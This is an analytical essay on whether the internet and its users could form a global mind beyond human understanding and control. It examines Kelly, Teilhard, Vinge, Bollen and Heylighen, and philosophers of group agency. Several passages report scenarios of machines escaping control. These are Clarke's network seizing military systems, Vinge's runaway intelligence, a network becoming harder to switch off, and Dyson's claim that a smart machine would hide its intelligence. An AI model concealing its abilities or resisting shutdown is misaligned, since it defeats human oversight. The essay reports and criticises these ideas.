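# Can a network of people, computers and telephones become a mind beyond its designers' understanding and control?

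## The claim and the three questions inside it

The global mind is a hypothetical single mind made up of the world's connected people and machines. Some writers call much the same thing a global brain. Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, describes the idea in *Out of Control* (1994), a book about what machines and economies have in common with living things. His account takes up two paragraphs at the end of a chapter on business in a networked economy, and Elon University keeps extracts from it in a database of predictions.

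Kelly begins cautiously, writing that "there is a sense in which" such a mind emerges, but makes his other claims about it without hedging. He writes that the global mind joins computers to nature, "telephones and human brains and more". People will be unconscious of what it ponders, and they will be unable to understand or control its thoughts and the actions that follow from them. It will have no headquarters and no central "I", and Kelly expects many people to lose everything hunting for one. The network was still small when he wrote this. In a later chapter he cites an Internet Society estimate, from August 1993, of 1.7 million host computers and 17 million users, and remarks that nobody was in charge of the network even then.

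He gives one reason why people, however clever, will not understand the global mind: "the design of a mind does not allow the parts to understand the whole". The passage contains no further argument. He is presumably comparing the global mind to a brain. A nerve cell takes part in a person's thoughts without knowing anything about them, and people would have roughly the same relation to the global mind.

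A traffic jam is a simpler whole made of parts, and it is a useful check on how strong this reason is. Suppose, with invented but reasonable numbers, that each car in a stopped line on a motorway takes up 7 metres of road and each driver pulls away 2 seconds after the car in front. The front edge of the jam then moves back 7 metres every 2 seconds, or about 13 kilometres an hour, although no car reverses. As long as new cars join the tail as fast as others leave the head, the jam keeps its length and travels backwards up the road. A driver stuck in the middle sees little except the car in front and cannot notice any of this. But being part of the jam restricts only the view from the driving seat, and the same driver can go home, do the sum and understand the jam perfectly well.

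People compared the world's wires to a nervous system long before the internet existed. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables* (1851), in a passage reprinted in Rough Type's *Virtuality, net neutrality, privacy*, a runaway named Clifford tells a stranger on a train that electricity has turned the world of matter into "a great nerve" and the globe into a vast head. The stranger assumes he means the telegraph, and thinks it will be useful for catching bank robbers. The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave the idea a religious form. His essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, first published in 1947 according to Vidal (2021) in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, described an "envelope of thinking substance" growing around the planet, a "Brain of brains" with radio, television and electronic computers among its organs. Arthur C. Clarke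 turned the idea into a horror story in "Dial F for Frankenstein", which the SF Encyclopedia dates to January 1964. In it, the telephone network grows so interconnected that it becomes conscious. According to a summary by the journalist John Markoff in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, the network behaves like a newborn baby and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has credited the story as an inspiration. Kelly knew the religious version. Shortly before his own passage, he quotes an e-mail from his friend John Perry Barlow, who thought that computer enthusiasts were half-knowingly building a "Planetary Mind", and that Teilhard would be appalled at how prosaic the tools were.

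Teilhard also noted the weak point in the comparison with nerve cells. Thought in a brain comes from fibres that do not think, he observed, whereas every unit of the collective brain is already a thinker. He believed the likeness survived this difference, but the difference weakens Kelly's reason more. A nerve cell fails to understand the brain because it understands nothing, so its failure is little evidence about parts that can read, take measurements and compare notes. A better argument would have to show that even a thinking part must fail to understand the whole, perhaps because its model of the whole would have to include itself. Formal versions of that argument exist, and they do not rely on the comparison with nerve cells.

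### Three claims that come apart

Kelly makes three claims in this passage: that the network thinks as a whole, that nobody can understand it, and that nobody can control it. He presents them almost as a single argument, in which the network's parts cannot understand it because it is a mind, and apparently cannot control it because they cannot understand it.

Earlier in the same book, Kelly argues that people can neither understand nor control beehives, economies and other "swarm systems". He says people can't understand them because their causes are circular. A causes B while B causes A, and in a large enough web the causes of any event are so spread out that nobody can say what triggered it. People can't control them because no authority gives orders that the rest obey. If these arguments are good, they apply equally to an ordinary market, so a system like this wouldn't have to become a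 mind to be beyond our understanding and control.

He also argues that control doesn't require full understanding. People can grow tomatoes, and even improve them, without knowing exactly how a tomato cell works. His example of guiding a swarm is a shepherd who exploits the sheep's fear of wolves by using a dog that wants to chase them. The flock represents the swarm, but the dog plainly has a mind of some sort, and the shepherd controls it too, partly by making use of what it wants. So a system with a mind at work in it may still be controllable.

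| Case | Does it have a mind? | Does anyone understand it? | Does anyone control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheepdog | Yes | The shepherd, well enough to predict it | The shepherd |
| Market | None evident | Poorly | Governments nudge it; no trader runs it |
| Tomato plant | No | Not down to the last detail of its cells | The grower |
| Traffic jam | No | Yes, in outline | No driver inside it |

The entries depend on how strictly one defines the words. The shepherd can predict what the dog will do but cannot trace what its nerve cells are doing. He understands the dog well enough to get sheep through a gate, but not by the standard of Kelly's swarm chapter, where understanding means finding the true cause of a particular event. Failing to understand a thought also differs from being unaware of it, and Kelly predicts both. People might be unaware of a pattern in their own telephone calls but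 understand it at once when shown a chart.

Kelly was less sure that such a mind would be beyond human understanding than the global-mind passage suggests. Near the end of the book, he bets that artificial intelligence will be intelligent but not very humanlike, and that people will use some kinds of thinking that are inaccessible to them. But he also considers the opposite possibility, that a human brain may be able to grasp any kind of logic it can build or find. He closes the chapter expecting that "we'll surprise ourselves".

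"Control" is just as ambiguous. Kelly's shepherd cannot dictate the path of each sheep, but the flock still ends up in the right field. In his account, an economy can be tweaked slightly from within but not controlled from outside. The online summary of *Out of Control* likewise describes building guidelines and self-governance into such machines and giving up "some of our total control", so some control would remain. The global-mind passage has no such qualification. It could mean that people will not control the network in detail, which is true of most large human institutions, or that they will be unable to steer it at all, which would be alarming and would need far stronger evidence.

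### What it means for a mind to emerge

Kelly writes that the global mind "emerges" from a network, and both words need defining. A human-machine network is a set of people and machines linked so that the output of each can change what the others do. The telephone system together with its callers qualifies, as does a stock exchange where people and trading programs react to one another's prices. A warehouse of unplugged computers does not, and Teilhard's radio and television qualify only to the extent that the audience can respond.

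Most such networks are complex systems, meaning that they have many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to work out by studying each part alone. A mechanical clock also has many parts, but it is not complex in this sense, because they act in a fixed sequence that a patient person can follow from spring to hands. Kelly places the clock at one extreme and the swarm at the other, and gives the swarm four features: no control imposed from a centre, parts that act on their own rules, dense connections between the parts, and neighbours that influence one another in loops. He admits that nobody had systematically examined how much each feature matters. The traffic jam suggests that dense connections are optional, at least for simple effects, since a driver in a single lane responds to little except the next car.

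Emergence is the appearance in a whole of a pattern or ability that no part has alone. The jam travels backwards, for example, even though every car in it moves forwards or stands still. This is *weak* emergence, because the pattern follows in principle from the parts. A computer simulation given the spacing of the cars and the drivers' reaction times will produce a jam that travels backwards, although nobody programmed a jam. Emergence is *strong* if the new feature does not follow from the parts even in principle, so that a complete account of every car and driver would still leave it out. Nobody believes this of traffic, but some philosophers suspect that it is true of consciousness, and others doubt that strong emergence happens anywhere.

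The difference matters for Kelly's claim about understanding. If a global mind emerged weakly, its thoughts would be hard to follow because it had too many parts, it ran too fast and we had too little data. Better instruments and bigger computers might help, though perhaps not enough. If it emerged strongly, nobody could deduce its thoughts even from a perfect record of every message on the network. Kelly does not say which he means. His argument about circular causes needs only the weak kind, since a loop of causes can be impossible to untangle in practice even if it consists of nothing but its links.

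Emergence is also very common, and most of it has nothing to do with minds. Afflictor's *No One Is In Control, And Yet An Invisible Hand Governs* reprints Kelly's description of an ant colony moving house. Some ants carry the eggs west, others carry them back east just as fast, and others run to and fro carrying nothing. The move is a good example of parts that do not understand what the whole is doing, but by itself it is no more evidence of thought than the jam is.

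### Three grades of mind

"Mind" covers at least three things. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems. A fair test of a group's intelligence is whether it outperforms its best member working alone, because a group that only matches that member has added nothing. Agency is more demanding, because an agent must have beliefs and goals and act on them consistently. A group agent would have beliefs and goals of its own, as a company may seem to when it keeps the same policy even after all its staff have been replaced. Consciousness means that the system has experiences.

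These grades do not always come in order, though the word suggests they do. A chess program has a good deal of intelligence and, as far as anyone can tell, no experiences, while a newborn baby cannot solve much but, almost everyone supposes, has experiences. Going by Markoff's summary, Clarke's telephone network is closer to the baby, which is perhaps why it does so much damage. The jam has none of the three, since it solves nothing, wants nothing and presumably feels nothing.

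Kelly's vocabulary mixes the three questions. A thing that "ponders" sounds intelligent, a thing whose actions follow from its thoughts sounds like an agent, and a thing with an "I am" sounds conscious. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. Teilhard de Chardin, though exuberant, was more careful to separate intelligence from consciousness. On intelligence, he held that minds working together already achieve results that no member could achieve alone, such as the ideas of the atom and of evolution. But he conceded that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared on earth, nothing that stood to human thinkers as the "I" stands to the cells of a brain. He expected humanity to acquire such a centre eventually, though he allowed that it might take several million years.

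### Three views of the network

People who have thought about this since fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that the network is becoming a mind. *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) compares this process to the way a brain's higher abilities arise from a dense web of simple cells. It cites Peter Russell's earlier suggestion that a new level of organisation tends to appear once about ten billion units are tightly but flexibly coupled. Kelly is also in this camp, and in 2008 he returned to the idea with a set of levels and predictions.

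Others object that a group is not the kind of thing that can have a mind, however large or well connected it is. This is mainly a debate among philosophers, and much depends on what level of mind is meant, since it is far easier to accept that a committee solves problems than that it has feelings. If the objection is right, the network does not think, but that makes it no easier to understand or control.

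The remaining view is that networks can escape their designers' understanding and control without thinking at all. This requires only that their parts react to one another faster or in greater numbers than anyone can follow. Supporters of this view would point out that nobody planned the jam on the motorway and that no driver in it can end it.

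## The view that the network is becoming a mind

People who expect a global mind mostly argue by analogy with the brain. In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, Mayer-Kress and Barczys match the parts of a brain to those of a computer network. A person at a workstation corresponds to the cell body, which adds up incoming signals and fires if the total is high enough. Cables and satellite links correspond to the fibres that carry signals in and out, and a packet of data corresponds to a message crossing a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells.

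The result would be a self-organised system, one whose order nobody imposes from outside, and it would process information at a higher level than any individual can. Mayer-Kress and Barczys expect it to learn, solve problems without a central office and keep working when parts of it fail. They also expect it to emerge abruptly, once the network passes a threshold that depends on the number of nodes, the connections per node, the kind of connection and the amount of activity.

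This threshold is hard to test. The network now has several billion users, not far short of the ten billion units Russell thought necessary, and nobody has reported a sudden change. But Mayer-Kress and Barczys could reply that the connections are not yet "the right kind", a phrase they don't define precisely.

Size is another difficulty. Mayer-Kress and Barczys estimate that, because of the speed of light, a message needs at least about 150 milliseconds to cross the world and come back. The bursts of synchronised activity that they think bind a brain's perceptions together last only about 100 milliseconds. A planet-sized mind that worked in the same way would think more slowly than its members.

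### The argument in steps

Without the anatomy, the argument is short:

1. A brain gets its abilities from a great many simple units, the links between them and the way those links change with use. The material of the units does not matter.
2. The human-machine network has comparable units, links and feedback.
3. So the network can have comparable abilities.

Philosophers who think a group is the wrong kind of thing to have a mind reject the first step, or at least its claim that only the organisation matters. Researchers can partly check the second step by comparing the network's wiring and traffic with a brain's. They can test the conclusion directly by checking whether groups of people and machines, or crowds of AI agents, do things that their best member cannot. Even someone who accepts all three steps has reason to believe only that the network can become a mind, not that it is becoming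 one.

The immediate objection is that resembling a brain is not evidence of thought. River deltas branch much as nerve cells do, but they don't think. Stuff's *The Internet and the brain* quotes the artificial intelligence researcher Mark Humphrys, who dismissed such simple comparisons as "vague and unconvincing analogies".

Believers reply that they are comparing functions, not appearances. Mayer-Kress and Barczys admit that a brain and a computer network differ greatly as physical objects, so they base their analogy on what the parts do. This reply draws on functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by how its states interact, whatever it is made of. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel holds a strong version of this view in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*. He describes mind as abstract pattern that a brain or a computer can carry equally well, and treats web pages as possible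 neurons and the links between them as possible synapses.

This answers the complaint about river deltas, but if the function is what counts, believers have to show that the network performs it. Goertzel concedes that linking up just any population of programs is no more likely to produce a mind than wiring together pieces of brain tissue "willy-nilly" is to produce a working cortex. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher who also believes in a coming global brain, complains in Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that none of the proposals he had read was very clear about how the network would learn, think or solve problems. He and his colleague Johan Bollen tried to supply that explanation.

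### A web that learns from its readers

In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) began by admitting that the World Wide Web was very unlike a brain. A brain acts, perceives the effect and corrects itself. The Web, they wrote, "evolves, but does not adapt". People added pages and links, often badly, and nothing in the Web itself improved the arrangement.

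Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, base their remedy on Hebb's rule of learning in the brain, which holds that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active at about the same time. They apply the rule to web pages. If many readers go from one page to another, the link between the two should grow stronger. If readers regularly continue to a third page, the system should offer a shortcut from the first page to the third. It should also try links in the reverse direction, assuming that if honey is relevant to bees, bees are probably relevant to honey.

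Bollen and Heylighen assign numbers to these rules. Following a link adds 1 to its strength. Going from A to B to C adds 0.5 to the link from A to C, whether or not that link is visible yet. Each step from A to B also adds 0.3 to the link from B to A. They chose the 0.5 and the 0.3 more or less arbitrarily and did not think the exact values mattered.

In an invented example, a page on bees links to a page on honey, which links to a page on mead, but nobody has thought of linking bees to mead. All link strengths start at zero. The first reader goes from bees to honey to mead, which adds 1 to each of the two links used, 0.5 to the missing link from bees to mead, and 0.3 to each of the two reverse links. After ten readers have taken this route, the missing link has a strength of 5. Suppose the server displays any new link that reaches 5, and from then on six readers in ten take the shortcut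 while the other four still go through honey.

| Link | After 1 reader | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees to honey | 1 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Honey to mead | 1 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Bees to mead (the shortcut) | 0.5 | 5 | 13 | 21 |
| Honey to bees | 0.3 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Mead to honey | 0.3 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Mead to bees | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The shortcut gains 8 points from every ten readers, 6 from those who click it and 2 from those who take the longer route. Each of the two older links gains 4, so the shortcut soon becomes the strongest link. No reader proposed it and no author wrote it. If readers had ignored it, it would have gained 5 points for every ten readers while the older links gained 10. Because the rules only add points, it would never have become weaker, but better-used links could eventually have pushed it off a page that shows only its strongest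 links.

The rules also work locally, since the server needs data only on pages one or two steps apart. But shortcuts can become steps in longer paths, so in time a single link can replace a long chain. This is weak emergence, because anyone who had the three rules and a record of the clicks could work out every link by hand.

Bollen and Heylighen tested the idea on a network of the 150 most common English nouns, linked at random. Volunteers saw one word above a list of ten others and picked the one that seemed most closely associated with it, which took them to that word's own list. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with over 600 volunteers each time, and a typical volunteer made about ten choices. At first, the top words under "mind" were "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After volunteers had made 4,200 choices across the whole network, the top words were "thought", "idea",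 "knowledge" and "view".

The second run had different volunteers and a different random start, and it was the first to include the rule about reverse links. The groups of related words that formed in the two runs overlapped by 76%, although Bollen and Heylighen warn that two experiments are not an adequate sample. In the second run, at least six of the twenty strongest links got their first points from the shortcut and reverse rules, before visitors began choosing them. The procedure therefore proposed some links itself, which visitors then accepted or ignored.

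It was also biased toward words with many incoming links. These drew more visitors, whose clicks strengthened the links further, and in the first run almost every path ended in the same cluster of words. Words outside the cluster had few visitors, so their links developed little. Reverse links eased the problem by giving people a way out of the cluster.

The network did learn, in that its structure came to hold information its designers had not put there, but nearly every English speaker already had that information. The experiment did not test whether the finished network could solve any problem better than its best volunteer, and it is hard to see how a list of words associated with "mind" could. It is evidence that a network can store what its users know without anyone organising the effort, but storage is the easiest function of a brain to imitate.

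Heylighen and Bollen wanted the Web to move from memory to thought, and proposed a mechanism called spreading activation. A search would first give a score, called activation, to the pages that best matched the question. Each page would pass part of its score along its links, sending more along the stronger ones, and would add up any scores it received from other pages. The process would repeat until a good answer appeared or the scores faded away.

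Their example is a dog that keeps licking a mirror. An ordinary search for those words might find nothing. But activation could spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and reach a page about animals that like to touch glass. In the final stage of their scheme, the Web would discover rules nobody had entered, such as that mirror-licking is a symptom of some nervous disease. Human brains would also be part of the system, and a thought might pass from one user to the Web, then to another user and back again.

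Of the three grades of mind, they had a plan for intelligence but only hoped for agency. They wondered whether individuals would agree to join a system "they only partially control", and suggested that people might have to contribute knowledge in return for using it. They doubted that shared knowledge would automatically produce shared goals, and saw "huge obstacles" to any practical scheme for reconciling everyone's interests.

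### Search engines that harvest judgement

The public Web never adopted these rules. That would have required changing how browsers and servers communicate, since servers would have needed to track not only the page a reader had just left but also the one before it. Ordinary links still stay where their authors put them. Learning from users still became common, but mostly through services companies added on top of the Web. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a later historical review, cites personal recommendations, wikis and collaborative filtering (suggesting things to people because similar people liked them) as signs that the net is "turning into a nervous system for humanity".

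George Dyson, a historian of technology quoted in Kelly's *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (2008), makes the same argument about search engines. He imagines a machine that connects everything, collects all the data in the world, and then has "all available minds" teach it which connections are meaningful. The machine needs only fairly simple procedures to strengthen the good connections, and it makes money throughout. Dyson thinks the result would be an intelligence, and that it is not far off.

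This is a commercial version of Bollen and Heylighen's experiment. A person who searches for a plumber and clicks the third result unintentionally gives a small opinion about plumbers. Dyson argues that nobody has to program good judgement into the machine, because its users supply it for free. The argument is weakest where it moves from collecting judgement to having it. An electoral roll officer can accurately record what a million voters think by counting their ballots, without needing an opinion. A search engine also combines judgements about millions of topics and applies them to new questions. Whether the combination is intelligent depends on what it can do, but Dyson describes only how someone would build it.

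By 2019 Dyson had become less interested in evidence of that sort. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson (2019) argues that much of the internet's most interesting computing has become analog, meaning that information lies in continuous quantities, such as how often something happens relative to other things, and not in exact strings of code. He thinks brains work this way, and that people are now building such systems on a huge scale although "nobody's organizing it".

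The computer designer W. Daniel Hillis replied in the same discussion that the difference between continuous and discrete signals is an engineering matter, since either can represent a quantity as precisely as one likes. Dyson agreed that he was making too much of the distinction. His more problematic claim is that a truly intelligent machine would be intelligent enough to hide its intelligence, so one should believe in it without proof. If he is right, a network that shows no sign of intelligence is as much evidence for a global mind as one that does, and no observation could settle the question.

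### Networks that "wake up"

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied much less on the likeness between networks and brains. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. One is that large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. The others are intelligent computers, very close connections between individual people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

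He thought that building networks and better interfaces was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because human beings already contain the solutions to the hardest problems. Even in 1993, he reckoned, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks in any written intelligence test. Teilhard's awkward observation that the units of a collective brain can already think then becomes an advantage, because the network only has to combine their thinking instead of producing thought from unthinking parts.

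That is a better argument than the one from nerve cells, but Vinge's PhD with a workstation is one person with a good tool, which is far from millions of people acting as one intelligent entity. Combining thinkers can also make the result worse, as can happen when a dozen colleagues write a document together.

According to Gizmodo, Vinge still included an "Internet Scenario" in a later essay, as one of five possibilities that he thought could each happen by 2030. That deadline has not passed. But if a superhuman intelligence arrives by then, it may be a computer program trained by one company, and his date would be right even though the network had not become a mind.

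Vinge is also the most pessimistic of these writers about control. He expected the change to be a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He thought competition between nations and companies would defeat any attempt to forbid it, although people might influence how it started. Goertzel expected much the same kind of mind, but he wanted researchers to understand it early so that they could guide its growth.

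### Kelly's attempt at a testable version

In 2008, Kelly tried to state the idea of a global mind as a claim that evidence could count against. *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* proposes that all the world's connected computing devices form a superorganism, a whole made of parts that can largely function on their own, like bees in a colony. He calls it the One Machine. He describes four levels through which it might develop, each blending into the next, and makes a prediction for each.

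| Level | What it means | Kelly's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured | A very large machine with behaviour of its own at large scale | It keeps growing, and its energy use per kilogram approaches that of a living thing |
| Autonomous | It shows some self-repair, self-defence or control of its own goals | Within a decade, more stabilising feedback and more self-managing traffic |
| Smart | It learns and pursues resources without being aware, as Kelly supposes a rat does | It learns more languages, answers more questions, anticipates people more, handles more money, creates more wealth and becomes harder to turn off |
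| Conscious | It has some sense of itself | It develops an active map of itself, which includes a map of the map, and a governing sense of "otherness" |

Kelly suspected that the One Machine had passed through the first two levels and was just entering the third. The levels usefully separate things that his 1994 passage treated as one. The predictions are less useful, because only the one for the autonomous level has a deadline, and it depends mainly on patterns in internet traffic, which raise problems of their own.

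The energy prediction for the manufactured level is too easy a test to pass. Kelly gives the resting rate for living cells as between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram, and reports that the most efficient common servers of 2005 used 11. But a 60-kilogram refrigerator that draws 100 watts uses about 1.7 watts per kilogram, which is within the range for living cells.

Kelly's prediction about learning has turned out to be right, but it is weak evidence that the internet is a superorganism. Online services now translate many more languages than the dozens he mentioned, and chatbots answer questions for which Google in 2008 could only list pages. However, he predicted only that there would be more of everything, and people who considered the internet a very large tool would have predicted the same in 2008. A useful test would look for something that a superorganism would do and a tool would not.

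Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learned from text written by enormous numbers of people, which fits Kelly's description of an intelligence "extracted from billions of humans". But individual companies trained the leading models in their own data centres and used the rest of the internet mainly as a source of text. Goertzel had expected the whole Web to serve as the computer, which he thought made more sense than building a special machine. He calculated that a machine of 100,000 top-quality chips, begun in 1996, would match only 25,000 new chips by the time its builders finished it in 1999, because chips doubled in speed every eighteen months. Companies built the special machines anyway. In Goertzel's terms, the Web became the home of intelligent programs but has not evidently become a mind.

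Kelly's evidence that the network was already behaving like a clever animal has a similar weakness, because it describes decisions made by company managers. He notes that "el Goog", his collective name for the big cloud companies, looks for cheap energy, attracts clever people and gathers money. If these companies count as agents, that is because of how companies work, and a well-run nineteenth-century railway would be an agent for the same reason.

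His prediction about dependence is harder to check. The network carries more of people's money and work than it did in 2008, but there is no standard measure of how hard it would be to turn off, and nobody will turn it off to find out. In *Technium Unbound*, a talk on the same theme, Kelly (2014) says that people would not survive if the whole technological system stopped, and worries that there is no backup. He may be right, but dependence is poor evidence of a mind, since cities depend just as heavily on their water supply. It is more relevant to control, because people who cannot safely switch a system off have lost one of the simplest ways of controlling it, whether or not it thinks.

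Kelly suggests testing for the self-map by disturbing the network's picture of itself and seeing whether the rest of the network is disturbed. In one sense the internet passed this test long ago. Its routers, the machines that direct traffic, keep tables of where to send data next. Together the tables form a kind of map that is constantly updated, and if someone corrupts enough of them, traffic goes astray. But few people would call a routing table self-aware, so the test is too easy to pass unless it also requires the map of the map and the sense of otherness. Kelly does not say how anyone would detect a sense of otherness in a network, so the prediction about the conscious level still has no working test.

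Kelly became more cautious. In the 2014 talk he put the system "somewhere just above the manufactured level" and compared it to a planet-sized mushroom, perhaps slightly autonomous and not necessarily smart. Six years earlier he had thought it was about to become as clever as a rat. He lowered his estimate even though the network had grown enormously, which suggests that the scale is hard to apply even for the person who devised it. Kelly also said that he and the neuroscientist David Eagleman were trying to work out what evidence would convince a sceptic that the internet had a superintelligence, but did not have an answer.

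## Arguments over whether a group can have a mind

No measurement of the internet would persuade someone who doubts that any group can have a mind. Philosophers who argue about this mostly discuss groups far smaller and better organised than the internet, such as courts, companies and ships' crews. The strongest case for group minds is that groups can be agents, which can be argued using a group of only three judges.

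### Three judges and a verdict

A court has to decide whether a man must pay for an injury. Under the law he is liable if his negligence caused the injury and he also had a duty to take care, and otherwise he is not. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, supposes that the judges vote like this:

| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
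|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge has reasoned correctly, but the bottom row is inconsistent because the court accepts both conditions for liability and then finds the man not liable. A and C form the majority on the first question, and B and C form it on the second. Only C accepts both conditions, so only C votes to hold the man liable.

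If the court counts votes on the verdict, the man goes free, but a majority of the judges rejects each possible reason for freeing him. If it counts votes on the two conditions and applies the law to the result, he is liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' opinions on every question can't be sure of being consistent.

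He also gives a more extreme case, in which three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a majority of two to one, so if the company decides by its votes on the conditions, it will adopt a plan that every owner rejects.

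Changing how votes are counted does not remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit describe their earlier proof that no procedure meeting certain minimal conditions will always turn members' judgments into consistent group judgments. A group could require unanimity, but Pettit notes that it would then be unable to decide many pressing questions.

Pettit argues that any group with a shared purpose is under great pressure to be consistent, since policies that contradict each other can't all serve one purpose. He imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Different majorities of its members could support all three policies, but the party would be ridiculed if it adopted them all. So it has to let its earlier decisions settle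 some of the later ones, whatever its members now think. Pettit argues that a group that does this has judgments and intentions of its own and acts on them fairly reliably, which is enough to make it an agent. He accepts that it is an odd one, with no eyes or memory except its members' and no opinions outside a narrow field.

This is a good argument for group agents, but it also counts against Kelly's claim that the design of a mind doesn't allow the parts to understand the whole. A court with a view of its own is a mind in at least this thin sense, and its judges know exactly how it reached a view that most of them reject. Anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work out the verdict, so the emergence is weak, and a legislature that dislikes such verdicts can change the rule.

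### Whether the members already explain everything

On an older view, statements about what a group believes are shorthand for statements about its members. Pettit quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that saying a class of workers is determined to resist a law just means that all or most of the workers are. The company that adopts a plan none of its owners wants is hard to explain on Quinton's view. But a more careful version can still be defended, because the owners' votes and their agreement to follow a rule completely explain the decision.

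The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins raised a similar question about intelligence in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which describes how a navigation team on a US Navy ship finds the ship's position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship take bearings on landmarks and report them by telephone. Another sailor writes them down, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. The sailors taking bearings don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter can work without seeing the landmarks. Hutchins treated the whole team, including its chart and instruments, as the system that works out the position. Thinking spread across people and their tools in this way is called distributed cognition.

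Robert Rupert and other critics object that the individuals and their tools already explain what such a team does. Once we know what each sailor saw, said and drew, they argue, positing a team mind explains nothing more. Rupert also argues, according to Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent*, that only something with experiences can have mental states, and that groups have no experiences.

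Those who defend group minds reply that describing the group often explains an event better than describing its members. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, gives the example of an army's choice of where to land. "Because that gave them the clearest path to the capital" explains the choice much better than a list of the motives of every general, sergeant and private would. Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, points out that economists successfully predict what firms will do by treating each firm as a single agent, and argues that we should accept successful theories as literally true unless we have a reason not to.

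Rupert is probably right that a full account of the sailors leaves nothing out. But the same would be true of a full account of one navigator's nerve cells, and we still say that she worked out the ship's position. So we should judge the group-level description by whether it is useful. List makes this point about thermostats. A thermostat has something like a belief and a desire about the temperature, but we gain nothing by calling it an agent, because a simple mechanical explanation is available.

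### The population of China as a brain

These groups can decide, plan or navigate without feeling anything. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a case to test whether organisation alone could produce feelings. Each person in China gets a two-way radio and instructions, and plays the part of a nerve cell, sending a signal when the right signals come in. Together they control an artificial body just as a brain would. Functionalism seems to imply that this system has whatever mental states a brain has, since its states interact in the same way. Block thought it absurd that the system would be conscious, and concluded that functionalism leaves something out.

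A brain has about 100 billion nerve cells and China has about 1.4 billion people, so each person would have to play about 70 cells to simulate a brain. If a nerve cell responds in 5 milliseconds and a person takes a second, the system would run 200 times slower than a brain and take more than three hours to simulate a one-minute headache.

Functionalists answer that a nerve cell doesn't look capable of feeling either. List quotes the philosopher Bryce Huebner, who finds it hard to imagine a conscious collective but just as hard to imagine a conscious mass of neurons, blood and bones. The sense of absurdity may not be universal. List cites one study in which people were much more willing to say that groups have intentions than that they have feelings, and another which suggests that reluctance to attribute feelings to groups depends partly on culture.

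Another reply is that common sense would probably count Martians as conscious if they talked and behaved like us but had no nerve cells. So anyone who denies that Block's China is conscious has to say what important property nerve cells have that a Martian might also have. The philosopher John Searle, who agrees with Block here, calls it the brain's "causal powers" but leaves future scientists to find out what those powers are.

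These replies make Block's intuition look like weak evidence, but they don't show that the radio network would feel anything. They also support Kelly less than they might seem to, because the population in Block's example copies the organisation of a brain exactly, and nobody has arranged the internet that way.

### The case for a conscious United States

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, moves the argument from an imaginary country to a real one. He addresses materialists, who think that people are conscious because their matter is organised in the right way, without any immaterial soul. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, which implies that consciousness doesn't require much intelligence. They also accept that intelligent aliens could be conscious even if their bodies were very different from ours.

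Schwitzgebel then imagines animals with stranger bodies. Supersquids have most of their brain in a thousand detachable tentacles, which communicate by light and can hunt separately while the animal continues to think as one. Antheads look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but in place of nerve cells they have ten million insects, none of which knows who Shakespeare was. If both are conscious, a conscious being can have physically separate parts, and its parts can be animals.

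The United States also has gaps between its parts, and Schwitzgebel argues that it does at least as much as a rabbit. Its army moves around mountains without crashing into them. It counts itself in a census, announces its opinions and threatens other countries. Its people also exchange a lot of information. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If just one three-hundredth of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, 300 million Americans have about as many connections with one another as there are in a brain.

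This last comparison is the weakest part of the argument, and he doesn't rely on it heavily. He grants that a download wouldn't be conscious, however large it was, because the information has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour and perhaps some self-monitoring.

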